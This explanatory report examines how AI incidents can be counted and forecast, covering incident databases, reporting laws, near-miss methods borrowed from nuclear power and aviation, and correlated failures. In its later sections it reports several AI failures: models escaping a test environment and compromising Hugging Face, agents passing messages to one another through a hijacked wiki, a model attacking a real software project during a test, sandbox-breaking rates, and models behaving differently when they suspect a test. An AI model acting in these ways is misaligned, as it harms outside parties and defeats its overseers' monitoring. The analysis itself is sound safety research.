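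The database can also attract attention to the harms it records. Early in 2026 its blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. If stories like that lead readers to submit more deepfake cases, the reporting rate will rise for deepfakes but not for other types of incident.

The OECD offers a partial correction by showing incidents as a share of all AI news, and it notes that this share has fallen. But news is a poor measure of exposure. If AI news triples, perhaps because of stories about companies' share prices, while incident stories double, the share falls by a third, whether or not AI has become safer.

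### Estimating what both collections missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many patients their registers have missed. With two lists of incidents, the formula is:

estimated total = (incidents in list A × incidents in list B) / incidents in both

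Suppose list A has 200 incidents, list B has 300, and 60 appear in both. List B contains 60 of the 200 incidents in list A, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 300/0.3, or 1,000. The two lists together contain 440 different incidents, so 560 would be on neither list.

This method works only if being in one list does not make an incident more likely to be in the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor don't meet that condition, because both depend on news and, according to Mengesha and colleagues, probably share many of the same sources. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen but newspapers cover only 200. The database records 120 of those, the monitor records 150, and 90 appear in both. The formula gives 120 × 150 / 90 = 200, which is the number of incidents the newspapers covered, so the estimate leaves out the other 800.

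Duplicates raise the estimate instead. If the monitor split each of its 150 incidents into two entries and an analyst failed to merge them, the formula would give 120 × 300 / 90, or 400. That is closer to the true total only because the error from duplicates partly offsets the underestimate.

The method could badly undercount AI incidents, as the chatbot cases show. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases in the AI Incident Database and three in the OECD monitor. If all three were among the six, the formula would estimate a total of six cases for the United States. Most of the 4 million bad conversations presumably did not end in injury, but it is hard to believe that only six people were harmed and that the press found every one.

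A useful second list would have to find incidents without relying on journalists, for example through hospital records, insurance claims or companies' own logs. Companies know the most about their failures but have good reasons not to disclose them. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains that a written record of harm could become evidence against the company in court. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would share incident data through a network of databases, but concedes that after eight years this has not happened as planned. Some laws now require incident reports, but mainly for the most serious cases.

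### A forecast of six to eleven times as many incidents

The first forecasts from this data came from the 2025 hackathon, where the team modelled yearly totals in the AI Incident Database. The team used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, in which the expected total grows by a constant percentage each year. They let the growth rate change in 2021 and gave recent years more weight. They used a second model to divide each total among seven types of risk, and ran simulations to produce a range of possible outcomes.

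The middle forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, or about 44% a year. The 90% range for 2030 is about 1,250 to 2,500, which the team described as a 6- to 11-fold increase. But that comparison uses a base of 215, which the team gave as the 2025 figure but which equals its 2024 total. Relative to the middle forecast for 2025, the increase is 4- to 8-fold.

The team tested the model by forecasting each of three past years from earlier data. It compared the results with a simple baseline, the average of the previous three years scaled up by recent growth.

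| Year | Incidents recorded | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 7 too low | About 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 29 too low | 21 too low |
| 2024 | 215 | 11 too low | 55 too low |

The model's average error was 16 incidents, against 26 for the baseline, but the baseline was closer in two of the three years, so the model's advantage comes entirely from 2024. An even simpler method, assuming that incidents would grow by 52% as they did in 2023, does about as well for that year. It gives 227 incidents, an error of 12.

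The test was also easier than a live forecast. When the team built the model, it already knew that growth had sped up around 2021 and included that change, but a forecaster at the end of 2021 would have had little evidence of it. The yearly totals came from the 2025 version of the database, which included incidents that editors had added late.

The 90% range has weaker support than the middle forecast. The team adjusted the range's width until it included all three test years, so the test could not fail. Even without that adjustment, three years would be weak evidence, because a range that is right only 70% of the time would include all three about a third of the time. The range may also be too narrow for 2030. Its relative width, apparently measured as a multiple of the forecast, averaged 1.68 in the one-year tests but is only 0.66 for 2030, even though a total five years away should be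 more uncertain than next year's.

The forecasts for individual risks depend heavily on the team's assumptions. The model predicted that socioeconomic and environmental incidents, the smallest category, would rise from 4 in 2024 to 20 in 2025, while malicious-use incidents would fall from 83 to 76. Nothing in the recent data supports such a rise. The likely cause is that the team blended its estimates with an equal split among the seven types, which raises the forecasts for small categories and lowers those for large ones.

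So far, the database's growth looks broadly consistent with the middle forecast, which implies about 380 incidents between August 2025 and July 2026. Editors added 466 in those months. This isn't a fair test, because some of the incidents they added happened years earlier, and they will later add more that happened in those months. A proper score would count incidents by the date they happened, once most of the late entries had been added.

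A correct forecast would help the database's editors, or a regulator that had to read every record, decide how many people to recruit. Like any forecast of a total, it wouldn't identify the dangerous systems. It also wouldn't show whether AI was becoming more harmful, since wider use or more reporting could produce the same growth. The team acknowledged that it was forecasting recorded incidents, but still recommended that policymakers concentrate on the categories with the most growth. That recommendation doesn't follow unless those categories also represent the most harm.

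The total may also stop growing for reasons unrelated to safety. The team reported that one person had compiled about half of the database's reports. If that person stopped, the count could fall sharply, but the model does not allow yearly totals to fall. Human editors could also run out of time. At NIST, McGregor warned that misuse is "approaching an infinity", and Mengesha and colleagues suggest using surveys instead of individual records for harms as common as sexual deepfakes.

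Abraham and colleagues later made a narrower forecast, for self-driving incidents in the same database. Their model predicted 0.8 incidents in every month from March 2025 to February 2026, with a 95% range from −0.9 to 2.5. They acknowledge that the lower limit is negative because the model was not designed for counts. The forecast is a reasonable baseline for testing better models, but it gives no warning of a change because it is essentially the long-run average repeated twelve times. The forecast period was also already over when the paper appeared in April 2026.

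### Estimating the present

Much of the 2026 work is about the present. In a talk at NIST, McGregor promoted "nowcasting", estimating what is happening now from reports that are still arriving. Health agencies do this during epidemics, when many of this week's cases will not reach them until next week.

Abraham and colleagues adapted the method to AI incidents. They measured how long news reports took to appear after each incident and used the delays to estimate how many reports were still to come. Their fitted curve for self-driving incidents implies that about 59% of reports appear within 30 days and 82% within 180. If six reports have appeared about incidents from a month ago, the nowcast is 6/0.59, or about ten reports.

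This corrects for late reports but not for incidents that nobody reports. It also assumes that reporting delays stay the same, but a major scandal may make journalists cover the next case sooner. Abraham and colleagues list changing delays as a problem for future work.

They then tried to place each month in one of six phases borrowed from public health, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". To test the method, they applied the same rules to the AI Incident Database and to California's collision reports. The two sources gave the same phase in only 15% of months, compared with the 10% expected by chance. This matters because self-driving cars have much better data than most AI systems. Without official records, researchers can't make this comparison.

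Abraham and colleagues concluded that models alone are inadequate and that panels of experts should decide which phase an industry is in. To demonstrate this, they used database reports to select Waymo's first California incident in 2016, an early Cruise crash in 2022 and the Cruise accident of 2023. They point out that choosing these events identified two of the most important shifts in their statistical analysis of 2019 to 2025 data. But they already knew the industry's history and had seen those data, so the exercise shows only that experts can explain the past. A stricter test would give experts only the reports available at the end of 2021 and ask them what phase the industry was in.

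McGregor judged nowcasting possible "but also super hard". That seems fair for the delay correction, which is standard statistics, but it is too optimistic for the phases, given how little the two sources agreed.

### Matching past failures to planned uses

The database can also help someone who is about to deploy a particular system. The post *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes a method from Trustible, which sells AI governance software. Kornilova works at Trustible, and the company sponsors the database, although it did not sponsor the post.

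Searching by product name works badly, because a popular model may have hundreds of incidents in unrelated settings, while the most relevant failure may involve a competitor's model. Trustible compares intended purposes instead:

1. A language model reads each incident and writes a short statement of what the system was for, as someone might have written it before deployment.
2. It writes a similar statement for the use that a company is planning.
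3. Software converts both statements into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then finds the incidents whose purposes are closest.

A company planning to offer programmers live code suggestions might therefore see an incident in which another firm's tool produced unlicensed code. It could check for that problem before launch, even if the two products had nothing else in common.

The method usefully finds failures that have happened to similar systems, but it isn't yet a forecast because it doesn't estimate how likely they are to happen again. A purpose with twenty matching incidents may be dangerous or just widely used. Kornilova and colleagues also warn that finding no match is not evidence of safety, because the database contains mainly incidents that journalists or academics noticed.

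The matches may also look better than they are, because the language model writes the statement of purpose after reading about the failure and could include details that hint at it. For example, it might describe a recruitment tool as "ranking applicants using historical hiring data". The mention of historical data is a clue to the bias that later emerged, and the original developer might never have written it down.

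A live test could show whether the matches predict failures. Trustible could save the matches for several hundred planned uses, wait a year and ask the companies what went wrong. It could then compare how often each type of failure occurred in the uses matched to it and in the other uses. The companies would have to report failures that never reached the press, as well as deployments in which nothing went wrong.

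## Mandatory reports and near misses

Companies know about many failures that newspapers never report, and a few governments now require them to disclose some of these. In November 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found mandates specific to general-purpose AI only in China, the EU, California and South Korea. New York's governor signed another the following month. The EU and the two US states set different deadlines. All three mostly require companies to report harm that has already happened, and none requires them to report how much people use the system that failed.

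### The EU's two reporting duties

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page, covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people's credit. The provider, usually the developer, has 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

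The AI Act doesn't require reports of near misses. Its definition of a serious incident, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers only an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as an aim of the scheme, but reports are required only after one of these outcomes has occurred.

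Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, even though the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law passed this summer, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, and Article 73 is in a later chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* accordingly lists the duty as applicable to AI in several kinds of regulated product.

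However, the postponed chapter contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that they start in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers therefore have a duty to report incidents in a category that is not yet in force. A court might find a way to enforce the duty sooner, but many reports are unlikely before the end of 2027. Most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will also be exempt until their designs change significantly.

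Even if Article 73 worked, it would give forecasters an incomplete list of incidents. When an AI system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, the article requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. If a hospital chatbot that qualifies as a device injures a patient, the injury is reported through the separate system for medical devices. Anyone who wanted all the harms caused by hospital chatbots would have to combine reports from both systems.

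The EU's other duty covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs of the voluntary code of practice that supplements this duty assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. The code, the Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

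The code requires each report to give the start and end dates of the incident, or the best approximations, and to identify the model version involved. Both details are useful for forecasting, and press-based records often lack them.

Incidents would still be difficult to count. A developer may put several similar incidents into its report on the first one, so there can be fewer reports than incidents. There can also be more, because the developer must send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. An incident that took 13 weeks to resolve could produce five documents. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* criticizes the Commission's template for having no clear field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

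Under the code, developers report near misses only as patterns they can reasonably connect to a serious incident, and the initial report may leave them out. A company with 500 near misses and no serious incident would report none of them. The Act's confidentiality rules apply to everything the company reports.

The code also tells developers to look for incidents in press reports and incident databases. This is sensible, but it makes developers' reports less useful as an independent second list for capture-recapture, because some of them will cover incidents they found in the AI Incident Database.

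### What outsiders have learned from the first EU reports

The AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In a prominent case that July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI told both the public and the AI Office.

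*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One difficulty is that the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, as *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) points out. If the exemption covers incidents during that testing, the reports will omit unreleased models, which are often a company's most capable.

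OpenAI also filed a report about agents that took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. The Commission confirmed the filing but would not give its date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The incident happened in the spring, but without the filing date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported it promptly. OpenAI said the industry has no established standard for disclosing unintended behaviour of this kind, PYMNTS reported, citing Reuters.

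According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU, so it evidently did not yet have a reliable count.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute lists four kinds of incident:

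- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

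Only the last type of incident can qualify without anyone being harmed. The thresholds are so high that in many years there may be no incidents to report. A report must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The state keeps the reports out of public records, but from 2027 it must publish an anonymised annual summary.

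New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish annual reports. The bill legislators first passed would have covered some near misses, such as a critical failure of safety controls that clearly raised the risk of disaster. The amendments replaced that bill's definition with one close to California's, which simplified compliance for companies but removed the part of the law most useful for forecasting.

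| | EU Article 73 | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | Applies, but the rules that define high-risk systems start in 2027 and 2028 | Voluntary; the AI Office can enforce the duty behind it | In force | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours |
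| Near misses | No | Only patterns linked to a serious incident | Only some cases of deception | Much as in California |
| Amount of use | No | No | No | No |
| Data for outsiders | No duty to publish reports | Confidential | Annual summary from 2027 | Annual reports |

### Thresholds and anonymity in nine industries

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reviewed reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Its evidence suggests that companies pay close attention to reporting thresholds. For example, some US states did not require companies to report thefts of encrypted data, and companies did not report them even when the thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole received 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

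A vague reporting threshold has a similar effect. When US rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that the defects were related to safety, and one later recalled cars for the same fault. DLA Piper notes that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves many terms vague or undefined. If companies interpret these terms differently, those with cautious legal departments could report more incidents, and a forecaster could wrongly conclude that their products are more dangerous.

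Reporting can be nearly complete when enough people take part. The review cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator, the FAA, whose main reporting system is supplemented by at least ten others. By contrast, in a European poll, only 10% of consumers who had a problem with a product told a government agency, while 81% told the retailer or service provider and 26% told the manufacturer. If AI users behave the same way, regulators will need companies' complaint records as well as their own.

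People who fear punishment report fewer incidents, and different kinds of incident. Anonymity can reduce that fear, but investigators cannot ask an anonymous reporter for more details, which would make it hard for a forecaster to merge duplicates or find out how often the system had worked properly. Confidential reporting, in which the recipient knows the reporter's name but doesn't pass it on, seems a better fit.

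The review also found that systems rarely succeed at both punishing companies and learning from them, because the threat of a fine discourages candour. The Commission's draft guidance gives Article 73 both purposes. Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may help, though act legal questions whether this principle will hold in practice.

Near misses are attractive partly because there are so many of them. In one hospital study that the review cites, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Most near-miss systems are voluntary, and writers on the subject agree that these systems should not punish people who report their own mistakes.

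### Do near misses predict accidents?

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew descending towards Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an ambiguous approach procedure and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew that had not heard about the near miss made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

It is much harder to show that the number of near misses predicts the number of accidents. The best-known claim comes from *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) by H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company. Heinrich estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. If this ratio were fixed, 3,000 harmless accidents would imply ten major injuries, and halving the number of harmless accidents would halve the number of major injuries.

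Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, points out that the records behind the ratio have not survived and that Heinrich described them differently in successive editions. Other estimates vary widely. Barach and Small (2000), in *Reporting and Preventing Medical Mishaps*, put near misses at 3 to 300 times as common as harmful events, so 3,000 near misses could correspond to anywhere from 10 to 1,000 harmful events.

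US workplace statistics are also hard to reconcile with a fixed ratio. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, recordable injuries and illnesses in private industry fell from 3.6 per 100 full-time workers in 2009 to 2.8 in 2019. The rate of fatal injuries, which also covers government workers, was 3.5 per 100,000 in both years. The number of recordable cases per death therefore fell from about 1,030 to 800. Some of the fall may reflect employers recording a smaller share of minor injuries, which would be another reason not to forecast deaths from minor cases.

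A ratio can also fail because small and large accidents have different causes. In 2004, BP's Texas City refinery had the lowest injury rate in its history, according to the US Chemical Safety Board. An explosion there the next year killed 15 people. The injury rate reflected slips and cuts, not whether the refinery could keep flammable liquid inside its equipment.

Less serious events are still useful. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, studied more than 25,000 US mining establishments and found that those with a higher number of less serious incidents were also more likely to have a death. This supports using such incidents to rank workplaces by risk, even though no single ratio converts them into a number of deaths. The case for near misses is strongest when they share a cause with the accident, as they did at Dulles.

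### How the US nuclear regulator weights a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades near misses through its Accident Sequence Precursor program, which estimates the probability that an event at a nuclear plant would have led to reactor core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

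In August 2020 a violent windstorm cut the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa off from the electricity grid. The reactor shut down, the plant's diesel generators powered its cooling and the core was undamaged. The NRC put the probability of core damage at about 8 in 10,000. A simplified version of the calculation, with invented inputs chosen to match that result, has four steps:

1. Treat what went wrong as certain. The storm cut the power, so that has a probability of 1.
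2. Give the equipment that worked its usual chance of failure, even though it worked this time. Suppose both generators fail in 0.4% of such events, and that in 15% of those cases nobody restores power before the core overheats.
3. Multiply along that path to core damage: 0.004 × 0.15 = 0.0006.
4. Add the other paths. If the generators run but the cooling fails for another reason with a probability of 0.0002, the total is 0.0008.

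Suppose that one generator had been out of service for repairs and the other had a 5% chance of failing. The first path would have a probability of 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075, and the total would be 0.0077. The storm and the outcome would be identical, but the event would weigh nearly ten times as much. A simple count of near misses would give both events the same weight as a one-in-a-million precursor.

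The structure resembles the Task Force's model of genocide in countries already in crisis, except that the Task Force estimated its probability from past genocides. The NRC has hardly any cases of core damage to learn from, so it calculates the probability from the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators, whose failures engineers can observe much more often.

Adding up the weights gives an estimate of how often accidents should happen. Minarick and Kukielka (1982) did this for the NRC in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, using 169 precursors from 432 reactor-years between 1969 and 1979. They estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. The one severe accident in that period, at Three Mile Island in 1979, gives a rate of 2.3 per 1,000. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Three Mile Island was among the precursors.

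US plants have since run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years without another such accident, while the estimate implies there should have been between 7 and 18. The gap probably reflects both the many safety improvements plants made after 1979 and an estimate that was too high, as the industry argued at the time. Unlike an unweighted collection of near misses, the method produced a number that later experience could contradict.

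### What pilots' reports can and cannot count

The crash near Dulles helped persuade the US government to create the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others describe safety problems in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes their names, and the FAA cannot use the reports to punish them, with some exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports.

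NASA warns users that these reports do not measure how common a problem is. If NASA receives 500 accurate reports of separate altitude errors in a year, at least 500 such errors happened, but the true number could be 600 or 50,000. The FAA knows how many flights took place, but dividing 500 by that number would give only the rate of reports.

The protection from punishment also affects what people report. A pilot who files promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, so pilots have a particular reason to report mistakes that somebody else may have noticed. If the FAA introduced software that detected altitude errors, reports of them could double without any change in how pilots fly.

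To measure rates, many airlines download data from aircraft recorders after routine flights and count events such as landing approaches that were too fast. This gives them the number of events and the number of flights, but only for problems they have thought to measure. A pilot can report a danger that nobody had defined, such as an ambiguous chart. AI developers probably also need both automatic counts from their logs and a safe way for staff and users to describe problems that the logs don't classify.

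It is uncertain whether the confidential part would work for AI. US railways copied the model, again with NASA receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. The nine-industry review notes that AI developers compete intensely, are reluctant to share technical details and mostly have no labour unions, whereas in aviation unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programs.

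### Coding the July 2026 test

An AI near miss occurred in July 2026 during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity task with internet access switched on and the model's cyber safeguards switched off. The model attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. The institute's account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), says that no harm resulted.

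Had the target been a simulation, this would have been evidence of a dangerous tendency but not a near miss, because nobody outside was exposed. A database built for forecasting could code the event like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date of event | July 2026 |
| Date of public account | October 2026 |
| System | Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without cyber safeguards |
| Setting | Test by a government institute |
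| Event | Attack on a real, unrelated software project |
| Harm | None, according to the institute |
| Class | Near miss |
| What prevented the harm | One code for each barrier, such as human review, the testers stopping the run or a flaw in the attack |
| Opportunities | Number of runs of the same scenario |

This would count as an incident under the AI Incident Database's rules and as a hazard under the OECD's. The mandatory schemes probably would not cover it, because nobody suffered the kind of harm that the EU's definition requires, and California's exception for deception applies to a model that deceives its own developer.

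The entry for what prevented the harm determines how much weight a near miss deserves. Suppose a project's volunteers accept 5% of well-disguised malicious changes, and 30% of the accepted changes reach users before anyone notices. The probability of harm would be 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%. If the attack could never have worked, the probability would be close to zero. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured failure rates for such barriers as thoroughly as nuclear engineers have for diesel generators. Even a rough scale (below 1%, 1% to 10%, above 10%) would be better than giving every near miss the same weight.

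An analyst must also account for the missing safeguards, because a deployed model that normally refuses such tasks would get into this position less often. Following the NRC's method, the analyst could treat the safeguards' failure as another step with its own probability, though that probability is hard to estimate for a model that can look for ways around the safeguards.

The institute later replayed the scenario a known number of times and counted the attacks, which gave it an attack rate that news reports cannot provide. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate, although its answers to separate questions often described attacking as harmful. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, October 2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their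 output also mentioned being tested more often.

### Do test rates carry over to real use?

Anthropic publishes similar rates from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to stop a model from reaching anything outside it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

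These numbers have a denominator, so they don't rise when journalists pay more attention or when a product gains users. Readers still need the scenario counts to interpret them. With 1,000 scenarios per model, the two newer models would have 31 and 33 cases, which is no evidence that either is safer. The gap between them and Mythos 5 would be far too large to be chance in a test of that size.

Turning such a rate into a forecast requires an estimate of how often real tasks offer the same opportunity. If one task in 10,000 did (an invented figure) and the model behaved as it did in the test, a rate of 3.1% would mean about three cases per million tasks. Real sandboxes should also be stronger than the weakened test sandbox, which would lower the number.

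A more serious problem is that a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports a separate test in which a pre-release version considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

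The observed rate is an average over two kinds of run:

observed rate = s × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (rate when unsuspicious)

Here s is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test. The higher s is, the less we can learn from the results about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect one. If s were 96% in Anthropic's sandbox too, an observed rate of 3.1% would be consistent with a rate of anything from 0% to 78% in the unsuspicious runs, since 0.031/0.04 is about 0.78. If s were 50%, the upper limit would be only 6.2%.

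The same doubt applies to the improvement over Mythos 5. If both models broke the rules in 39% of runs where they didn't suspect a test and in none where they did, and only the newer model ever suspected one, it would have to do so in 92% of runs to bring its rate down to 3.1%. This scenario is extreme and probably false, because a model can voice suspicion without acting on it, and Anthropic has good reason to train its models to respect a sandbox. But the published percentages alone can't rule it out.

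Some evidence points the other way. In the replays of the July scenario, telling Mythos 5 that its target was real did not change how often it attacked, which suggests that its behaviour did not depend much on whether it believed it was in a test. But it may have disbelieved the message, and the result may not hold for its more suspicious successor. A model that suspects tests everywhere might also behave just as carefully in real use, at least until it learned to distinguish real use from tests.

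Developers could check by counting the same behaviour, under the same definition, in real sessions. It would appear in about 39 of 100 sessions with a comparable opportunity if the true rate were 39%, and in about three if it were 3.1%, so 100 sessions would be enough to tell a real improvement from an artefact of testing. The hard part would be finding 100 sessions in which the model had the same opportunity and no more evidence than usual that it was being watched.

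## How far countries and AI systems are alike as things to forecast

AI is harder to study than politics in most respects, but easier in that researchers can repeat a scenario. The UK AI Security Institute could replay its July scenario as many times as it wanted, while political forecasters have to learn from events that each happened once, such as those in Syria in 2011.

The table below also includes published software flaws, which resemble AI deployments more closely than countries do. A public system already forecasts which of these flaws attackers will try to use.

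| | Countries | Published software flaws | AI deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and lifespan | About 160, most of them decades old | More than 318,000, some over ten years old | Uncounted, and a version may last only months |
| Full population known? | Yes | Nearly | No |
| Speed of change | Years for institutions, weeks for protests | Risk can jump within weeks | An update can change behaviour overnight |
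| Who observes events | Journalists, governments, monitoring groups | Security firms' sensors | Mainly developers and their customers |
| Who gains from hiding them | Governments | Attackers, and companies they have broken into | Developers and their customers |
| Can one fault strike many units? | Sometimes, as when uprisings spread | The list counts a shared flaw once | Yes, wherever products share a model |

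### What carries over from politics

Some lessons from the political programs are mathematical and don't depend on AI systems being like countries. Two examples are the low precision of most warnings of rare events and King and Zeng's correction for case-control samples.

Other lessons depend on how people compile the records, which the two fields do in much the same way. Both have contested definitions and rely heavily on news reports, so the maintainers of an AI database should expect the same problems with duplicates, late additions and changing press coverage.

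The analogy is weakest for the predictors. Knowing that factional democracies are unstable doesn't help anyone choose which AI systems to inspect. The causes of failure probably change over time in both fields, but we can't infer from the 2010 model's loss of recall within ten years how long a model that forecasts AI incidents would stay accurate.

### Where AI is harder

Goldstone and colleagues measured their predictors two years before each onset of instability. Many AI deployments did not exist two years before they failed, and others were running on a different model at that time. A forecaster can compare Kenya in 1985 with Kenya in 1986, but a chatbot's record from last year may in effect describe a different system.

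The number of AI systems in use is also unknown. Even if developers disclosed how many customers they have, analysts would still have to agree on whether to count the underlying model, the product built on it, or each installation of that product, such as one hospital's.

AI incidents are also easier to hide than civil wars. A government can't hide a war that kills 1,000 people for long, but a company may be the only party that knows its chatbot misled a customer. The reporting rate is therefore likely to be much lower for AI incidents than for civil wars, and to vary more between companies than between countries.

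### Fifty incidents from one update

Suppose 50 hospitals each report a chatbot incident in the same quarter. The hospitals might run unrelated chatbots that failed for unrelated reasons, or all 50 chatbots might use the same model, and an update made that model give wrong drug doses.

| | Unrelated failures | One faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 50 | 50 |
| Independent faults | 50 | 1 |
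| 95% interval for the average number of faults per quarter | 37 to 66 | 0.03 to 5.6 |

An analyst can estimate the fault rate to within about a third from 50 separate faults. If there has been only one fault, the upper limit of the estimate is about 220 times the lower limit, so faulty updates of this kind might happen several times a quarter or once in ten years.

Analysts can still learn a good deal about safeguards from the shared update. If 200 hospitals installed it and only 50 had an incident, analysts could study what the other 150 did differently. But they can't tell from one update how often updates go wrong, or whether this developer's updates are worse than a rival's.

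Most real cases would fall somewhere between these extremes, because products that share a model also have their own instructions, filters and users. Survey statisticians use a standard formula for such groups:

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of incidents, m is the number in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For 50 incidents in a single group:

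- If ρ is 0.02, they carry as much information as 25 independent incidents.
- If ρ is 0.1, they are worth about 8.5.
- If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about two.

More reports from the same group add very little information. If the correlation between incidents in a group (ρ) is 0.1, 5,000 incidents from one update would provide only as much information as ten independent ones.

Correlation between incidents makes a forecaster's recall harder to estimate. If a forecaster had flagged 40 of the 50 hospitals, recall would be 80%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points if the incidents were independent and 14 if they were correlated with ρ = 0.1. A team that expects to detect a decline in its model from 50 incidents a quarter could therefore have to wait much longer than it planned.

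Shared faults also make yearly totals harder to forecast. If incidents were independent and averaged 20 a year, the total would typically vary by four or five. If the same average came from two faults a year, on average, that each struck ten deployments, the total would typically vary by 14, and about one year in seven would have no incidents.

Countries aren't fully independent of one another, as the Arab uprisings showed, but they don't all change at once, as AI systems built on the same model can. A shared model does make it easier to prevent repeat failures. If 50 hospitals use the same chatbot and the first to get wrong doses reports them promptly, the other 49 can switch it off, whereas a coup in one country seldom reveals a specific defect that its neighbours can fix.

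### Forecasting which software flaws attackers will use

FIRST, an international forum of computer security teams, publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). Every day, EPSS gives each flaw on the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list a probability that sensors will detect an attempt to exploit it in the next 30 days.

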